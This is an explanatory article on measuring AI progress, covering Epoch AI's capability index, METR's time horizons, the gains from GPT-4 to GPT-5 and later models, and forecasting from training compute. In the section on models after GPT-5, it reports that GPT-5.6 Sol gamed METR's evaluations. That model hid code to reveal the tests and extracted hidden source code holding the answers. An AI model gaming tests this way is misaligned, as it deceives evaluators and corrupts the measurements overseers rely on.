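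Scores change when Epoch AI adds data, because it fits all the models and benchmarks together. If somebody reran the older model in the example on the medium benchmark and got 18% instead of 27%, the log-odds would fall to −1.5, the benchmark's difficulty would rise to 3.5 and the newer model's ability would rise to 4.5, although nobody had retested the newer model. New benchmarks are particularly likely to cause such changes, because few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates difficulty in that situation. Fixing two models' scores makes the cause of a change harder to see, because any change in the estimated distance between those two appears as a change in every other model's score. It is safest to compare two models within one release of the index and to note its date.

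### Measuring ability in human time

An ECI score has no everyday meaning. METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025 to measure ability in familiar terms, by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. A model attempts each task several times with the same instructions, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

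METR next fits a curve to the model's results. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is σ(β(log h − log t)), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. But METR measures difficulty by timing people and gives each model its own slope β, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores and gives each benchmark its own slope.

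For example, a model that completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 28% of eight-hour tasks has odds of success of 4 at 15 minutes and about 0.4 at eight hours. Making tasks 32 times longer therefore divides the odds by about 10. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds fall to 1, a quarter of their value at 15 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, dividing by 4 is about 60% of dividing by 10, and 60% of the way from 1 to 32 is about 8. The 50% horizon is therefore about 8 × 15 minutes, or two hours, while the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is about two thirds in this example. Since *h* and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of reliability.

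A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

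### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

*Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR changed the set of tasks in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, which had little effect on the results.

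METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5, although neither model had changed. Both changes were within the published margins of error, but together they raised the ratio between the two horizons from about 26 to about 61. The estimated rate of progress since 2023 rose by about a fifth. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

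METR made a further correction in March. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a term in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the term lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Do the scales measure distance?

A scale can put models in the right order without measuring how far apart they are. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this linearity depends on choosing a logistic curve. Someone could stretch the top half of the scale, bend the curves to match, and predict the same benchmark scores.

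The time horizon has a real unit, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps for a model. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, rather than assuming the shape of that relationship. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain. Their method also predicts held-out results better than METR's does. The finding is particularly relevant to GPT-4's successors because GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so they had to cross the range where difficulty hardly rises.

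The two scales largely agree, which would be surprising if either were badly stretched over most of its range. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the others. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. When Epoch AI launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. This agreement isn't conclusive, because both scales assume logistic curves and depend heavily on technical tasks with checkable answers. It is good enough to support a claim that one jump was three times another, but not that it was 1.2 times another.

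### Whether one number is enough

Both scales also assume a single underlying ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists this as a standard assumption of item response theory, along with the assumption that, for a given ability, success on one item doesn't affect the chance of success on another.

Models violate the first assumption systematically. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models also do better than predicted on GeoBench. The assumption fits even less well when models are compared with people, because some tasks are trivial for humans and hard for models. For this reason, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for every test-taker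 instead of one.

A single number works fairly well for comparing successive general-purpose models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single-ability fit explained 81% of the variation on average. A single number works badly for specialised models, which can get a low ECI despite being excellent at one thing, and Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Statistical methods cannot correct flaws in the benchmarks themselves. If developers train towards popular tests, the index will overrate their models, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others.

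### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. The writer Nathan Witkin emphasizes this in *Against the METR graph*, using METR's own list of differences. Software must be able to score the tasks, few of them penalize a single mistake, nothing changes unless the model changes it, and there is nobody to negotiate or compete with. In METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline.

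METR agrees that the level of a model's horizon depends on the kind of task. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a co-author of the original study, reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. However, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains. A software horizon is a poor guide to what a model can do in an office, but it may be a decent guide to how fast models are improving there.

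Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since presented METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, noting that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Witkin was right that checkable tasks make the models look better than they are, though the models' improvement at such tasks is real and rapid.

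### Few long tasks and guessed times

The time horizon is least reliable at its upper end, where the newest models are. Time Horizon 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. METR thinks that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that even individual timed attempts are often off by a factor of two or three. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks.

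With so few long tasks, a handful of them can greatly change a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best models of 2025 fell, and that the tasks' topics were public, so a developer could inflate its model's score even by accident. When METR left out all the public tasks, most models' horizons barely moved, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

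The curve itself can also mislead. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's actual failures on a few very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. The 80% horizon is even less certain, and critics disagree about whether it is too high or too low. METR's alternative curves raise it by up to 100%, whereas *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that it is about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

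Witkin also notes that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional network, had around three successful attempts per task, and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On a sample of issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. METR thinks this affects the level of the horizons but not the trend. If every recorded time were double the true one, every horizon would double too, and the time between doublings would stay the same.

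*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), a reanalysis, supports METR on this point. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

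Witkin replied to METR that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. The right specialist might finish long tasks much faster but could hardly speed up short ones. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is about seven and a half doublings. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 3 hours, there would be five and a half, and each would have taken over a third longer. The reanalysis could not rule out this kind of error, because ErnestScribbler had no data on whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data. For now, the doubling time is the firmest number METR produces, and the best way to test it would be to time specialists on a few dozen long tasks.

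### Which scale to use

The ECI is the better choice for measuring the overall gap between two general-purpose models released since 2023, because it draws on many kinds of task and doesn't depend on a few long ones. One commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* complained that the index left out models from before 2023, which rules out a comparison with GPT-3. METR's time horizon series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so it is the one to use for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though METR measured the oldest models only on the 1.0 tasks.

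The time horizon also suits questions about the pace of progress, as long as the answer relies on the trend across many models and not on the latest data point. A gain that looks unusually large on one scale is worth checking on the other before calling it a break in the trend.

Plain percentages are still best for comparing two recent models on one kind of work, as long as the benchmark is not close to saturation and both models took it under the same conditions. An employer cannot use any of these measures to decide whether to hand over a job to a model. Some work needs success rates above 98%, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. A trial on the actual work would be cheaper and more informative.

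A forecast question on either scale should specify the version and the date of the estimate. "Does GPT-5 have a time horizon of more than three hours?" would have resolved as "no" in August 2025, when the estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, and as "yes" in January 2026, when it was 3 hours 34 minutes.

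## Measuring the gain from one generation to the next

Even on a single scale, the size of the gain depends on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. If generations are defined by version name, the comparison is with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5 scores 24 points higher on the ECI. If they are defined by training method, the new generation began with o1-preview in September 2024, and GPT-5 is a later model of the same kind, 3 points above o3. If they are defined by training compute, there was hardly a new generation. People who disagreed about whether GPT-5 was a leap or a disappointment were mostly comparing it with different models.

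### What a version number used to mean

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates, from the hardware and the length of the training run, that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 68 times as much. That was a fairly normal increase. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that each whole version number had historically meant around 100 times the compute. The forecaster Wildeford's *GPT-5*, written just after that model's launch, says half a number meant about 10 times. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* compares to repeating all of GPT-2's training a million times.

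Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 is only about 6.6 × 10²⁵, three times GPT-4's figure, with a wide range around it. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering, so GPT-5's training compute is harder to estimate than most models'. But even if the true figure were five times the estimate, the increase over GPT-4 would be about 16-fold, well short of 100-fold.

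In Epoch AI's view, OpenAI broke the pattern because it had found that the training after pretraining was cheaper to scale. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. The methods behind reasoning models then made later training far more productive, and tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training could give the same overall performance. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

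OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a much larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and spare computing power for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed the later training as far as it could on a smaller model, and GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. This account is an outsider's reconstruction, but GPT-5 was not unusual in the industry, since most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

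The saving can't last, because it depends on the later training using a small share of the total compute. Once the later training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds a lot to the total. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use much more compute than GPT-5. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it has not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version number marks a jump in scale, as version numbers once did.

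### Two steps on the time horizon

Measured by METR's time horizon, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though compute grew far less. Epoch AI calculated that the 50% horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete's newsletter article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* puts the horizons, in human working time, at about 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

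The two steps took different lengths of time, so a fair comparison needs a rate. A 36-fold gain is about 5.2 doublings, and GPT-4 came about 33.5 months after GPT-3, which gives 6.5 months per doubling. The same calculation works for any pair of models, including o3 and GPT-5. When METR published GPT-5's score, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compared it with o3's 1 hour 32 minutes.

| Step | Months between releases | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
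|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33.5 | 36× | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 28.8 | 25× | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 0.6 | 6.5 |

The rates are almost identical, although compute grew 68-fold in the first step and about 3-fold in the second. The third row shows the same pace, though its gain would look small on its own because it covers less than four months.

The close match in that third row is partly luck. METR's margin of error for GPT-5 alone ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours, so a ratio of 1.5 between two models could easily be measurement error. Starting from a different model also changes the result. xAI's Grok 4 held the record before GPT-5, at 1 hour 50 minutes, and was released only 29 days earlier. Between those two, the horizon was doubling every three months. Rates over such short gaps are close to meaningless, and the o3 comparison can show at most that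 GPT-5 did not obviously fall behind.

The first two rows are more reliable, but they use the tasks of Time Horizon 1.0. On the 1.1 tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 61 times GPT-4's, or 5.9 doublings at 4.9 months each. By that measure, the second step was larger and faster than the 36-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. However, METR never ran GPT-3 on the new tasks, so nobody knows whether the first step would have grown too. The 61-fold figure may also overstate the second step, which crossed the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The evidence supports calling the two steps similar in size, but not ranking them.

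The ECI is a rough second measure of these gains. Epoch AI extended the index to models from before 2023 to analyze whether progress had sped up. In that version, InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, scored 104.6, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. The gains were therefore 21 and 24 points, but InstructGPT's 90% interval runs from 80 to 112, so the first gain could easily have been the larger one.

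### How much of the gain came before GPT-5

On Epoch AI's index as of 1 September 2026, most of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had arrived by o3. GPT-4 scored 126.2 (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1) and o3 scored 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5), while GPT-5 is set at 150.0 by definition. The older version of the index had almost the same scores with wider intervals: 125.8 (114.6 to 132.7) for GPT-4 and 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) for o3.

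o3 had already covered 20.9 of the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 88%. The proportion is about the same for the time horizon, where 4.1 of the 4.6 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had happened by o3. Customers using o3 from April 2025 therefore had most of the improvement between OpenAI's two numbered generations before GPT-5 was released.

The remaining gain was small because little time had passed. OpenAI's models gained 10 points a year on the ECI from GPT-4 to o3, and 9.5 a year from o3 to GPT-5. The gain was smaller still over the best model then available, o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power per answer. o3-pro scored 147.5, with an interval of 146.0 to 151.3, and GPT-5's 2.5-point lead over it was within the margin of error.

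Dividing the models by training method moves the big step to the gap between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI's score rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by almost 14 in the next seven months, up to the full release of o1 in December 2024. Wildeford thought that o1 should have been called GPT-5, and Obsolete would have given the name to o3. If OpenAI had given it to o1, "GPT-5" would have scored 16.5 points higher than GPT-4 after 21 months, and the model of August 2025 would have followed as an upgrade of another 7 points. The same models would probably have had a very different reception.

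### The reception of GPT-5

Much of the press took GPT-5's launch as evidence of a slowdown. New Scientist reported that "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and the New Yorker asked what would happen if the technology never got much better. This view also reached the Trump administration, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote two days after the release that "The Doomer narratives were wrong".

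Obsolete asked the New Scientist reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks lay behind the claim that GPT-5's gains were smaller than GPT-4's. He cited MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. On HumanEval, the three models had scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-4's scores were already too high for GPT-5 to make an equally large gain on either test. GPT-5 eliminated four-fifths of the errors that GPT-4 still made on HumanEval, and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, had reached 99% on that test before GPT-5 came out. Wilkins acknowledged that it is hard to compare models released years apart, because people stop using the old benchmarks.

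Wildeford also called GPT-5 incremental, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He went through the benchmarks and found that GPT-5 trailed Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, did not beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, and improved on FrontierMath about as much as the trend implied. Experts he trusted were unimpressed, including the mathematician Daniel Litt, who noticed no improvement in mathematical work. Wildeford thought that steady, fast progress looks like this up close, and that only people with unrealistic hopes had reason to be disappointed.

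He did think GPT-5 ruled out the extremely rapid gains that some people thought reinforcement learning might now produce. They had reached that view after OpenAI's December 2024 results for o3 far exceeded forecasters' expectations. If reinforcement learning were producing such gains, GPT-5 should have been far ahead of earlier models, but it wasn't. That inference seems right for 2025, and it is the best argument that the launch was bad news for anyone.

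The case that GPT-5 was a major leap rests on comparing it with GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 update, solved 2.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and OpenAI reported a score of nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro. Processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were each a major leap over the previous generation, and attributed the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases.

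These comparisons are also biased, because Epoch AI deliberately chose benchmarks that people were discussing in each period and on which the earlier model had struggled. A later model almost has to improve dramatically on such tests, whereas it can't on tests that its predecessor had nearly mastered. Epoch AI called the exercise naive and subjective. Where it had no scores for the original GPT-4, it used later versions, which makes the gains look smaller than they were. The time horizon and the ECI are better evidence because nobody chose their tests to suit one pair of models.

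On those scales, the claim of a slowdown was wrong. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. "Incremental" and "major leap" are both defensible and hardly conflict, because Wildeford was describing four months of progress and Epoch AI was describing 29 months.

People who remembered GPT-4's arrival had another reason to expect more. Most had been using ChatGPT for only a few months, on GPT-3.5. That model had a time horizon of 36 seconds, and GPT-4 multiplied it by about eight. Obsolete points out that the first ChatGPT used technology that was nearly a year old, while OpenAI already had a far more capable unreleased model, so the public saw a year or more of progress in one winter. On the version of the ECI that goes back before 2023, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was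 about 7 points, more than twice the step from o3 to GPT-5.

By Wildeford's estimate, about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, and for them GPT-5 mostly replaced GPT-4o, not o3. That looks like a gain of about 20 points on the ECI, but GPT-5's score of 150 is for when it reasons at length, which free users seldom got. Among later models, GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers quickly, scores 15 points below GPT-5.5, which suggests how much this matters. Wildeford thought ordinary users gained most from GPT-5's speed, simplicity and lower rate of invented facts, none of which the ECI is designed to measure. OpenAI then lost some goodwill by withdrawing the old models without warning and by not showing which model had produced an answer.

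### The models after GPT-5

OpenAI has released a new numbered model about every two months since GPT-5. The table gives ECI scores for its main models, all from the 1 September 2026 version of the index. It leaves out the Pro versions so that the rows are comparable.

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Gain on the row above | Months since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | | |
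| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 2.6 | 14.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 2.4 | 2.5 |

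The score rose by 11 points in the 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the major version number stayed at 5. Individual version steps are a poor guide to the gain in score. GPT-5.1, which came out between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, scored 149.6, no measurable gain over GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 with a score of 166, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI had by then updated the index and GPT-5.6 Sol stood at 162, so Astra gained about 4 points over Sol, not the 5 suggested by Sol's older score in the table. The comparison with GPT-5 is simpler because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 was therefore about 16 points in 13 months, compared with 24 points in 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The later gain was a third smaller,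 but the average gain per month was about 50% higher.

Astra's gain was also uneven. It set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but scored 164 on the software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Some of the improvement was in speed. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

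OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the clearest measure of its gain over GPT-6 Astra comes from the composite index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. The index had changed in the meantime and GPT-6 Astra had moved up to 57, so subtracting its September score from GPT-6.2 Astra's would overstate the gain as 9 points. The same release included a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of its cost per task. For many customers this was the bigger improvement, though a ranking of the best models doesn't show it.

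The time horizon has become much less useful for following this series. METR published no figure for GPT-5.5 in its Time Horizon 1.1 results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking a task's rules to get a better score, and METR (2026) detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. METR has since moved to harder tasks, on which Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those horizons can't be compared with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes because the tasks were different, but the doubling time is clearly shorter than the roughly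 six months between GPT-3 and GPT-5.

Gains at work appear to be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap of that size is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are much tidier than research. More seriously, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, although four months is a short time to judge a trend. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead the ECI. A 16-point gain reflects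 a real improvement on tests, but it doesn't translate directly into jobs done.

### Why the steps keep getting smaller

The visible gain from one release to the next is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between them. At 14 ECI points a year, models released 29 months apart would differ by 34 points, those four months apart by fewer than 5, and those seven weeks apart by 2. Progress more than doubled in speed with the reasoning models, but if releases come eight times as often, each step is still smaller.

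The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Lee of how long each model has led the ECI. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, o1's, lasted just over three months. GPT-4 led for so long partly because it was far ahead of its rivals at launch and partly because the frontier moved little afterwards.

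Since GPT-5, the top score on the index has risen in small steps. Between August 2025 and June 2026 it rose seven times, from 150.0 to the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5. The average rise was 1.8 points and the largest was 3.2, while the interval around a typical leader's score extends 2 or 3 points in each direction. Most of the rises were therefore too small to show that the new leader was better than the old one. Someone who compared each new leader only with the last would usually have seen no clear improvement, even though the top score rose by more than 12 points in ten months.

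A developer could still produce a shock like GPT-4's by holding models back, as OpenAI did in 2022. Obsolete argues that competition makes this unlikely unless a company automates its own research and chooses to keep the results to itself. Otherwise, people will see a large step only if they skip some releases. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 20 months, so someone who last tried a model when GPT-5 came out would see a gain of that size if they tried one again in the spring of 2027.

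## Forecasting a model from its training compute

Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute months before it exists, because large data centres are hard to hide. From that estimate, a forecaster can predict the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token), convert the loss into task scores, and adjust for later training and the computing power the model uses while answering. Developers can predict loss very well, but converting it into task scores is less reliable, and forecasting those scores became much harder when reasoning models arrived.

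### Estimating the compute

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text, so compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow applies this formula to unofficial reports that GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. This gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

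When the developer keeps N and D secret, forecasters can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps a third of that, so GPT-4.5 took around 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4. Using the low or the high figure for both chips and days changes the compute estimate by a factor of about two.

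If a developer hasn't started training a model, the forecaster has to extrapolate from budgets. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at 3x per year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. But most of that money doesn't go into any one model's final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and GPT-4.5's final run accounted for less than a tenth of that. How much to spend on the final run is a business decision, and outsiders can badly misjudge it, as they did with GPT-5.

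### Predicting the loss

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect prediction scores zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their final losses with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

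The constants Hoffmann's group published were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the group's data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of its charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting software stop too early. The group's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The narrow margin of error should have been a warning, since justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

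| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Even the corrected constants are loose. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value.

Hoffmann's group used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. To predict the effect of ten times its compute, multiply N and D by √10, or about 3.16, each. With the corrected constants:

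| Compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold rise in compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.053, and the next lowers it by 0.035. The law itself implies diminishing returns, so they are not a sign that it has broken down. With the original constants, the first tenfold rise lowers the loss by 0.067, so the correction cuts the predicted gain by about a fifth.

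With compute fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) substitutes D = C/(6N) into the law and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero. The loss is lowest when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, so N and D should grow together. For Chinchilla, the corrected constants make both products about 0.028, so the model was close to the best split. The original constants make them 0.029 and 0.041, which would put the best split at about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, and the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper also supported about 20.

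Many developers now deliberately ignore that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio only minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. A smaller model trained on far more data takes more compute to reach the same loss but less to run. A forecaster who knows only the training compute therefore has to guess how the developer split it between model size and data.

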